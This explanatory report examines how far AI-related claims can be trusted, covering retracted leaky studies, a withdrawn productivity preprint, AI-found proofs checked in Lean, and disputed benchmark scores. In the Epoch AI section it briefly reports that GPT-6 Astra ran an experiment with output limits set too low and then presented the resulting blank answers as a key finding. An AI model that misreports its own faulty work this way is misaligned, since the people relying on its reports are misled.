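In October 2017, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh reported that a machine learning model could identify young people with suicidal thoughts from brain scans. The scans recorded brain activity while 34 participants, half of whom had such thoughts, considered words such as "death" and "trouble". The model classified 31 of the 34 correctly (91%), and the study made international headlines. Rea (2017), *CMU, Pitt Brain Imaging Science Identifies Individuals With Suicidal Thoughts*, a university press release, called the approach "innovative and promising". The publisher's release, reproduced in Scimex's *Using machine learning to identify suicidal patients*, described the accuracy as high but came with a note that larger studies needed to replicate the result.

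The team had tested the model by training it on 33 people, predicting the group of the one left out, and repeating this for each participant. This test is fair only if the person left out has had no influence on the model. The final model used only 6 of the 30 words and 5 of about 25 brain regions. Verstynen and Kording (2023), in *Overfitting to 'predict' suicidal ideation*, concluded that the team had chosen these words and regions by checking which ones gave the best accuracy across all the participants, including the one left out each time.

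There are about 594,000 ways to choose 6 words from 30 and 53,000 ways to choose 5 regions from 25, which makes about 32 billion combinations. If the scans contained no useful information and each combination did no better than a coin toss, the probability of any one combination getting at least 31 of 34 people right would be about 1 in 2.6 million. Around 12,000 combinations would still be expected to do it. The team's search would have tried only a small fraction of the combinations, so this rough calculation does not estimate how much the search inflated the score. But a search that keeps whatever raises the score tends to move towards combinations that score well by chance.

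Verstynen and Kording reran the model with the selection partly or wholly removed:

| Words and regions in the model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Original selection of both | 91% |
| Original words, all regions | 65% |
| Original regions, all words | 59% |
| All words and all regions | 41% |

The last figure is 14 people out of 34, which is well within the range expected from guessing. The original researchers had not shared the code for the selection step, so the critics could not reproduce it exactly. A similar search they ran themselves picked mostly different features and reached only 32% accuracy.

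Just, Pan and colleagues retracted the paper on 6 April 2023 (*Retraction Note*, 2023). They had confirmed the flaw while revising their reply to the critics, and said they hoped to show the method's value on new data. The retraction therefore leaves open whether scans can help identify people at risk.

Retraction Watch's *High-profile paper that used AI to identify suicide risk from brain scans* (2023) describes a very slow process. Researchers questioned the small sample on Twitter soon after publication. Verstynen wrote to the authors in April 2020 and submitted a critique to the journal that summer, but did not learn the outcome until 2023. Simon Eickhoff, a neuroscientist who had published an earlier critique, would have preferred to keep the paper online alongside the objections.

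Those objections were already public two years before the retraction, in *A critical reappraisal of predicting suicidal ideation using fMRI* (2021). For a forecaster, searching for critiques of a paper is more useful than checking whether a journal has retracted it.

### AI and the productivity of materials scientists

The third case never reached a journal, so there was no article to retract. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a preprint claiming that scientists at a large American company discovered 44% more materials with the help of an AI tool. He claimed an 81% increase for the most productive tenth of scientists, according to *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted*.

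The *Wall Street Journal*, *Nature* and *The Atlantic* covered the results, according to Futurism. Stanford University's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* reports that the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service cited them. This was a rare claim about what AI had done in a real workplace, so it was more useful to forecasters than another test score.

Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists thanked in the paper, took their doubts about it to the university, which conducted a confidential review. On 16 May 2025, about six months after the preprint appeared, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT asked the preprint site to mark the paper as withdrawn because the author had not done so.

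MIT cited student privacy and did not explain what was wrong with the data, so readers cannot tell which parts of the study, if any, took place as described. No one repeated the experiment and found a smaller effect. A forecaster who became more optimistic because of the 44% figure should return to their earlier estimate, but the withdrawal gives no reason to go below it.

### News and citations after a retraction

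Newspapers covered these reversals, though they ignored most of the failed attempts to replicate the famous link between a gene and depression. The *New York Times* covered the dispute over cancer microbes in August 2023, and the *Wall Street Journal* covered it after the retraction. Technology sites such as The Decoder reported MIT's statement.

*Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (Memon, West and O'Connor, 2025) compared 5,256 retracted papers with similar papers that had not been retracted. Papers with more citations before retraction lost more citations afterwards, and their retractions received more attention online. Well-known papers also tended to lose a larger share of their expected citations, although not all of the differences were statistically significant. Retractions of famous claims are therefore easier to find than retractions of ordinary ones, so famous cases are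 a poor sample of retractions in general.

Many retracted papers continue to be cited. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) sampled 400 retracted papers at random, and 53% of those it could trace were cited at least once by a work published a year or more after the retraction. It also searched a large collection of scientific text used to train AI models. For about 79% of the retracted papers in that collection, no other text in it mentioned the retraction, so a model could learn the claim but not that it had been withdrawn.

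### Leakage in other fields

Errors like those in the cancer and brain-scan studies are common. Kapoor and Narayanan's published survey listed 294 affected studies. By May 2024, their list on Princeton University's web page *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 studies in 30 fields, drawn from 41 papers that report such errors.

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish three broad kinds of leakage. In the first, researchers fail to keep the test data separate from the training data, for example by using the test participants to choose a model's features. In the second, a model uses information it should not have, as Epic's first sepsis alarm did by taking doctors' antibiotic orders as an input. In the third, the test cases do not represent the people the claim is about, as when COVID-19 models had to distinguish sick adults from children.

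Twenty of the 41 sources state how many papers they examined. Together, they found 560 affected papers out of 1,014, or 55%. The share ranges from 18 of 122 papers in one review of brain imaging to all 17 in a review of satellite imaging. The list leaves out reviews that found no leakage, so 55% is not a base rate. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan still consider 648 a vast underestimate, because in many fields most of the studies that researchers check systematically have leakage.

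Data leakage can greatly inflate a model's measured accuracy. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* describes an experiment by Yagis and colleagues, who tested models on brain scans divided into image slices. Accuracy was 94% when slices from the same person could appear in both the training and test data, but 66% when each person's slices were kept together. In the first case, a model can score well by recognising an individual's brain, which is much easier than recognising the disease.

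*Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* compared published results from 95 papers on diagnosing schizophrenia from the brain's electrical activity. The median best accuracy was 97% in analyses with leakage and 86% in those without. These were different studies, so leakage may not explain the whole gap. An accuracy of 86% would still be promising, and leakage often makes a method that works look better than it is.

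A more favourable review, *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?*, rated 85 of 91 studies as at low risk of leakage. Reporting may have improved, since almost all of these papers described how they had divided their data. But the reviewers had to rely on those descriptions. Readers of the cancer paper could not have learned from its methods alone that normalisation had marked the zeros. Gihawi and colleagues found this only by comparing the raw and normalised data, which the original team had made available.

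### Retraction counts among AI papers

Most retractions of AI papers have little to do with failed breakthroughs. *Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight* (Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan, 2026) found 335 retracted journal articles about AI. Journals retracted 155 of them in 2023, and 82% had appeared in special issues, which guest editors often run. The most common stated reason was compromised peer review, for example through fake reviewers. Only one notice gave statistical errors as the sole reason. The typical article had five citations, so few can have been publicised breakthroughs.

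Medicine shows the same pattern on a larger scale. *Paper Mill Subtypes in Medical AI* counted 2,872 retractions of medical AI papers and found that 57% involved paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated or low-quality papers to researchers. Of the 842 retracted papers it analysed in detail, 713 came from the journals of one publisher, Hindawi.

Counts of the official reasons for retraction can mislead. The database lists "unreliable results" for 95% of the 2,872 papers, but this is weaker evidence against medical AI than it appears, because publishers can reach that conclusion without testing a result. *RETRACTION* (2026), a notice from November 2026, concerns a machine learning paper on depression among IT workers. In it, the publisher lists six signs of manipulation, such as irrelevant content and compromised peer review, and says it found "one or more" of them. The publisher could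 not vouch for the paper's reliability, but the notice contains no report that anyone had tried the model on new patients.

*How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) found that 9,526 retractions by IEEE, an engineering organisation that publishes much computing research, give little or no reason. No one can sort these retractions into fraud, honest error and failed replication from the database alone.

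Low retraction rates are also a poor guide to quality. Demircioğlu found that journals had retracted about 6.7 of every 10,000 papers in radiomics, which uses large numbers of measurements from medical scans to predict things such as how a tumour will develop. Earlier studies that Demircioğlu cites estimate that 10–15% of papers in the field may contain errors serious enough to invalidate them. If that estimate is right, there are roughly 150 or more invalid papers for every retracted one. None of the major radiology or cancer journals, which publish most of the research, appears to have retracted a radiomics paper.

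The 10–15% estimate is uncertain, and not every methodological error changes a result. Demircioğlu notes that normalising training and test data together is a mistake but rarely creates a false finding. The cancer study was an exception, probably because its normalisation also used information about each sample's group.

The gap is understandable, because finding leakage can take months of unpaid work with someone else's code, and many teams share neither code nor data. Editors may also lack the expertise to judge a technical complaint, and a retraction can embarrass the journal. The cancer and brain-scan papers were famous enough to attract critics willing to do this work, and both teams had shared enough material for the critics to succeed. A less prominent paper with the same flaw, or a famous one with unshared data, could easily stay in the literature unchallenged.

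## Mathematical claims and computer-checked proofs

Journals took more than four years to retract the cancer microbe paper and more than five to retract the brain-scan study. Mathematicians can often test a claim much faster, because a proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion.

### Ten Erdős problems

Paul Erdős posed many difficult mathematical problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks them. Many are still unsolved. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified ten that were "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

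Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025) reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. According to The Decoder, "open" on the website means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

Weil was wrong to claim that the ten solutions were new. They may all be correct, and checking their proofs would not have exposed the mistake. GPT-5 was still useful because it found papers that the person who maintains the list had missed.

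Some of the criticism was inaccurate too. In the Bloomberg column *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) wrote that the model had "regurgitated" answers from the internet "as its own". According to Bloom, GPT-5 had supplied references, and it was Weil who presented the solutions as new. Olson also took the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". A forecast for AI in mathematics lowered on that basis would have proved badly wrong within a year.

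### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), that its AI agents had solved one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The question was whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The agents proved that it can if a suitable smooth external force acts on it. OpenAI published the proof with a version in the formal language Lean, which passed the computer check.

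A rearrangement of the equations shows where the difficulty lies. For a fluid of density 1, with velocity u, pressure p and viscosity ν, the outside force f is

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − ν∇²u

Anyone can write down a motion u that blows up and use this formula to calculate the force that would produce it. Normally that force also blows up, so the example proves nothing interesting. OpenAI's agents found a shrinking, stretching vortex in which the terms on the right grow without limit but cancel precisely enough to keep the force smooth.

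The general strategy, which came from the Madrid mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, is to add ever smaller and faster ripples to a flow. Fields medalist Terence Tao (2026) describes the slower motion as amplifying each new ripple until that ripple takes over, just in time for the next one. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had used this strategy to obtain a blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, but the force they needed was too rough to satisfy the Clay rules.

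About 10,000 agents worked on the successful attempt. They found the proof 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents, and another OpenAI model took 17 more hours to write and verify the Lean version. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

OpenAI had started its agents on all six open Millennium problems and a few others, then moved most of its effort to Navier–Stokes after an early success with the Euler equations. The headline therefore reported the best of several attempts. Choosing the best of several scores inflates results for diagnostic AI, but choosing a proof from many attempts does not affect whether it is correct. The unsuccessful attempts still matter for estimating how often such an effort will succeed.

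The BBC's headline was "OpenAI says it cracked 90-year-old maths problem in 88 hours", according to *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an essay by an unnamed Belgian researcher. The claim that OpenAI had cracked the problem was right, though the 88 hours don't include the years that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa spent on their method. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* went too far in calling the equations "fatally flawed". Real fluids consist of molecules and cannot reach infinite speed, so engineers have no reason to stop using the equations. Any engineering applications may be years away, if they ever come, according to Kovac, in *What does OpenAI's fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*

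### What Lean checks

A Lean file contains definitions, the statement of a theorem and a proof. A small program checks that every step of the proof follows from the definitions, earlier results and a few basic axioms. The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and however hard the proof is to read.

A proof checker such as Lean can't verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. For example, the twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two. The correct formal statement is that for every number n there is such a pair larger than n. If the author leaves out "larger than n", the pair 3 and 5 works for every n, and Lean will accept a one-line proof even though the conjecture is still unsolved. A person has to notice the omission, but this is much less work than checking a long proof, because they only need to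 examine the final statement and the definitions it uses.

OpenAI's theorem matched the Clay Institute's official problem, which offers four versions. The agents proved the two that allow an outside force, but most experts wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up without one. The mathematician Luis Silvestre told Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, that the official problem was settled but the most important one was still open. OpenAI disclosed the force, but only after an opening paragraph that omitted it.

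Nine days after the announcement, three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method can't work without the outside force. Howlett concluded that the result would never answer the question mathematicians care about, and that closing the gap would take a completely new idea. Two months later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released an answer, a proof found with heavy use of AI that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they also proved this for the Euler equations.

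*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks these results and a third by how well mathematicians had "digested" them. The Euler result ranks first and has both a proof written for human readers and a Lean version. Lean can verify a proof long before anyone can explain why the theorem is true.

### The dispute over credit

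Buckmaster and Alpöge had also been working on blow-ups before OpenAI's announcement, using AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The dates come from Quanta Magazine and OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 22 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge have a Lean-verified blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears a rumour that someone has solved two Millennium problems, and starts its own attempt |
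| 5 September | OpenAI's agents find the Navier–Stokes proof |
| 6 September | OpenAI finishes the Lean check and contacts Buckmaster and Alpöge |
| 7 September | Buckmaster announces the Euler result and describes the contacts with OpenAI |
| 8 September | OpenAI announces the Navier–Stokes result |

Quanta Magazine reports that Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have gained access to the pair's work through the pair's use of OpenAI's products. OpenAI denies that either saw any of it before publication. It acknowledges that the pair were first to prove the Euler result with a force, but says its proofs differ significantly from theirs. It also says it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this is unlikely.

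Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this from the published proof. The system is internal, and the paper lists only "OpenAI" as its author, a choice the Belgian essay criticises for hiding who contributed what. Even when there is no dispute, outsiders who can check a proof within hours may be unable to check how a company obtained it. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that AlphaProof had solved three hard competition problems, but the methods took more than a year to appear in a journal, according to Scientific American.

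The dispute over credit doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, but it matters to a forecaster who wants to know what AI can do alone. At a minimum, OpenAI's staff chose the problems, responded to a rumour, moved agents to the most promising problem and passed useful findings between groups. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, and Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work. The result is therefore excellent evidence that AI can finish a very hard research programme that people have begun, but weaker evidence that it can start one.

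### A faster algorithm with no practical speed-up

In October 2026 an AI result overturned two assumptions in theoretical computer science. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes a number of steps proportional to n² for a list of n numbers. Decades of work had produced only tiny improvements, and many researchers assumed that no method could lower the exponent. They assumed the same about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, which took about n³ steps for n points.

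*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) proves that both assumptions are false. It lowers the exponent for 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992 and the exponent for APSP from 3 to 2.9995. Anthropic's Claude discovered the algorithm and verified the main results in Lean. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who had earlier tried similar approaches without success, simplified and extended the algorithm. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed the same month.

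The new exponent would save almost no time on a real computer. If each method took exactly as many steps as its formula gives, the new one would be faster by a factor of

n² ÷ n^1.9992 = n^0.0008

For a billion numbers, that saves less than 2% of the time. The list would need about 10^376 numbers to halve the time, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. In practice the new method would be much slower than the old one, because the formula leaves out a constant multiplier that Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe as enormous. They call the algorithms "potentially impractical in their current form" and think the exponents can probably be improved.

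The result matters because computer scientists had used these assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard. They had shown, for example, that a faster algorithm for comparing two tree-shaped structures, such as folded RNA molecules, would give a faster one for finding shortest routes. The reverse also turned out to be true, so a faster algorithm for routes now gives a faster one for trees. For some other problems, such as finding three points on a line, the result provides no faster algorithm but removes a reason to think that none exists.

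A headline such as "AI breaks a decades-old barrier in computer science" would be accurate, while "AI speeds up route planning" would be false.

### The Fields medallists' objection

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but argue that companies harm mathematics by using such problems as benchmarks. They write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, someone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. The medallists fear that large numbers of hastily announced solutions will leave no time for this work or for crediting earlier research.

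Another Fields medallist, Timothy Gowers, declined to sign the letter. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) argues that mathematicians range from those who seek understanding in order to solve problems to those who do the reverse, and that neither attitude is wrong. He agrees that mathematics faces a crisis. He has had early access to OpenAI's models but says the company has never paid him.

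In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand, and that some human proofs are already too long for any one person to take in. M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding is the goal, but notes that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they publish.

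Recent cases support both sides. Buckmaster described one of the papers he and Alpöge had to release early as "AI slop", and apologised for it. But the 3SUM algorithm came with an explanation meant for non-experts, and a readable proof of the Euler equations result appeared within months. Capable people who choose to work on an AI proof can come to understand it quickly, though there may be too few of them if the number of proofs keeps growing. If the medallists are right, a solved problem is now a less reliable sign of a new method that will solve others.

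### Fields where checking is slow

AI companies have invested heavily in the idea that proving theorems is a step towards more general reasoning, as the Columbia University mathematician Michael Harris describes in Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*. The idea has some support, since general-purpose models have done well both in mathematics and on written medical cases.

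Much of AI's success in mathematics depends on being able to recognise a right answer. If a company's AI makes 10,000 attempts at a problem and each has a 0.1% chance of being right, about ten will be right. A perfect checker finds those and rejects the rest, so the company can announce a correct result even though its AI fails 99.9% of the time.

Suppose the same AI proposes 10,000 drugs and, at the same success rate, ten of them work. If the only quick test wrongly passes 1% of the bad drugs, about 100 bad ones pass along with the ten good ones, so only about 9% of the drugs that pass work. Most positive results in screening for a rare disease are wrong for the same reason. Finding the ten good drugs would take clinical trials, which are too slow and expensive to run on every candidate.

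The 2026 proofs are therefore a good reason to expect rapid progress on other problems whose solutions can be tested quickly and reliably, such as designing algorithms or writing software to an exact specification, but a weaker reason to expect it in medicine or materials science. Those fields also have quick tests, but the tests can measure the wrong thing. For example, Google DeepMind's crystal calculations did not account for disorder.

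## Company benchmark results, independent retests and everyday work

Most company claims about general-purpose AI models rest on benchmarks. A computer can mark many of these in minutes, so outsiders could in principle repeat them almost as easily as they could recheck a proof in Lean, but they often get different scores because the company tested another version of the model or ran it differently. Even a reproduced score may be a poor guide to whether the model can do someone's job.

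### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, and said the model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original problems that the research group Epoch AI collected from mathematicians, many of which would take a specialist hours. No earlier model had passed 2%. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI ran its own test and measured about 10%.

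Epoch AI offered some innocent explanations. OpenAI might have used a better scaffold (the software around a model), more computing power per question, or an earlier set of 180 problems, where Epoch AI used 290. The released o3 was also a different model from the one OpenAI had announced in December, according to ARC Prize, a foundation that had tested the December version on its own puzzles. ARC Prize said the released model was tuned for chat and products and run with less computing power.

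At the launch, OpenAI gave details that the headlines left out. It attributed the 25% to "aggressive" use of computing, and its chart included a lower figure close to the one Epoch AI later measured. It was slower to disclose that it had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and answers. Epoch AI said OpenAI had promised not to train on them, but outsiders could not check whether it kept that promise.

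A buyer who expected 25% in April 2025 would have been disappointed, but a forecast that models would soon reach 25% would have been far too cautious. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's September 2026 announcement of a new model, reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

The benchmark had changed by then. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that Epoch AI's corrections raised the scores and left the rankings broadly similar. Some of the failures recorded on the first version were therefore caused by errors in the benchmark. Such flaws are common in published tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 Epoch AI graded one newly reviewed benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and found too little information to judge four others.

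### ARC-AGI-3 on two setups

In March 2026, ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of small games without instructions. A model receives only a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted moves (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). It has to work out what the objects are, what each move does and how to win.

The score measures efficiency as well as success. It compares the number of moves a model makes on each level with a human baseline, the median among first-time players who completed the level. A score of 100% means finishing every level of every game in no more moves than the baseline. People can solve all the games, but few individuals would score 100%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

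The table gives scores from ARC Prize's tests. The December figures and those for GPT-6.2 Astra come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's annual results.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Best model at launch | 0.5% | – |
| July | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
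| November | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

ARC Prize verified both scores for GPT-6.2 Astra. In the standard setup, every model gets the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses features that the model's developer designed. For OpenAI's models, these features preserve the hidden reasoning between moves and summarise the history when it gets too long.

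In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined the poor results of GPT-5.6 Sol. The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI switched on the two settings it uses in its own products, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as much text.

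ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defends the standard setup as the fair way to compare companies, and says a truly general AI should be able to handle it. OpenAI argues that people should compare models as customers use them. Both positions are reasonable. Someone choosing a product will probably learn more from the adapted score, provided the product has the same settings. Someone asking which company is ahead needs the standard score, on which Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra. The headline "First model to reach 100%" is true, but the model it describes was second on the standard setup.

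News coverage in September often mixed the two setups. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, had compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with its predecessor's 7.8%, although only the 7.8% came from the standard setup. Blockworks' newsletter *Friday Charts* put the 99.9% beside Claude's 30.2%, also from the standard setup, and described the scores as the share of puzzles solved. On the standard setup, Astra led Claude by about 33 points, not 70. Buntz's (2026) same-day report, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, was better. It led with the lower score and used the rest of the headline to attribute the higher one to a custom adapter.

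TNW's headline gives the setup too much credit for the higher score, because the new model accounts for more of the rise. Replacing the old model with the new one on the standard setup raised the score by 55 points. Moving the new model to the adapted setup, with reasoning effort still at its maximum, added another 36. TNW's article calls the 55-point gain enormous.

The bigger inference was from success at the games to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people at almost anything. According to TNW, OpenAI presented the score as a sign that the era of AGI had begun. ARC Prize called GPT-6 Astra a major milestone but declined to call it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that the company published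 no result for the model on GDPval, its own benchmark of such work.

### Why honest scores differ

The time a model spends reasoning can change its score a great deal. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Cost of standard run | Adapted setup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% |
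| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort greatly affected results on the standard setup but barely affected them on the adapted one, where the model did not have to reconstruct its earlier thinking. The model did better with no reasoning than with a little. The maximum setting cost the least on the standard setup, perhaps because a model that works out a game's rules finishes it in fewer moves.

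Companies can also raise a benchmark score by running the model many times on each question. Suppose a model answers each question correctly in 30% of its attempts, and its wrong answers are scattered. With one attempt per question, it scores about 30%. If the company runs 100 attempts per question and submits the most common answer, the right answer appears about 30 times and each wrong answer far less often, so the score approaches 100%. Both scores are accurate, but few customers pay for 100 attempts.

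Prompts and tools can make an even larger difference. Zeng and colleagues built a scaffold called Schema, which has a model write each game's rules as a computer program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games with Schema, while the same model scored 13% with the official setup. The 95% is the team's own figure, and the team reran, at a higher effort setting, any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. This could only raise the total, but it can't explain a rise this large.

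A good scaffold can also make up for a smaller model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry built on an openly available Chinese model. It ran for nine hours on a single graphics card without internet access and scored 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard. The agents kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices rather than any single component, so a headline naming only the model would omit most of the explanation.

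Leakage can also inflate scores on public questions, and developers can tune their software on those questions without meaning to cheat. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the foundation reports leading scores only on questions it has not published. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on ARC-AGI-3's public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones. That gap could come from leakage, tuning or easier public games, and the two scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

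Finally, companies may change scores after publishing them. Fortune's Emily Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's September announcement and found that five figures had changed after publication, according to TNW. GPT-6 Astra's listed rate of false statements went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The FrontierMath score listed for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points from run to run, but Claude's score moved by almost ten. A buyer who compared the two models at the wrong time would have seen a much wider gap. There is little reason to assume bad faith, since some of the edits favoured Anthropic and an engineer outside OpenAI told Fortune that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch.

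Independent testers can avoid most of these problems by running every model themselves, but they still have to choose the tasks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put the model first on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, with 166 points against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. According to TNW, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 61 on a different index, the same as its predecessor and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Only the first index supported OpenAI's earlier claim that GPT-6 Astra was "the world's most intelligent" model.

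### Epoch AI's own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks that its own staff do, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles, and graded the output against the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Every output would have needed revision or been rejected if a person had submitted it.

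One failure shows the kind of mistake ordinary benchmarks miss. GPT-6 Astra was asked to run a pilot experiment on other AI models, and it set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. The code ran and an automatic grader might well have passed it, but a competent researcher would have noticed the mistake.

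The newer models of November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, were roughly tied on Epoch AI's index. But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on the work tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also chose their own output over better work by people, so benchmarks that use one AI to grade another may be unreliable.

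A 17-point gap on a small set of tasks is meaningful but imprecise. With 11 tasks, changing one task's score by 50 points moves the average by less than five, so several results would have to be unusual for the gap to arise by chance. But the tasks all come from one research organisation, whose staff also wrote the standards.

The finding that no model passed any task also depends on how Epoch AI chooses the tasks. It had removed the task of making a basic chart because Claude Fable 5.1 usually managed it in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If testers remove tasks once a model can do them, models will keep failing the tasks that remain. This is a sensible way to track the frontier, but the result doesn't show that AI can do none of Epoch AI's work.

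Another test meant to measure real professional work ranked the November models differently. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first despite its weakness at software engineering. Given these conflicting results, a company choosing between the models would do best to try them on its own tasks.

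Even when a record benchmark score is accurate, it may make little or no difference for many everyday tasks, such as getting help with an email. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) recommends Claude Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks but expects most people to notice little improvement over the Claude model they already had.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index applies a harder standard than a percentage of requirements met. It counts a project only if human judges find the AI's work at least as good as that of the freelancer who was paid to do it. The 240 projects come from fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. They were worth $144,000 in total, or $600 on average, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

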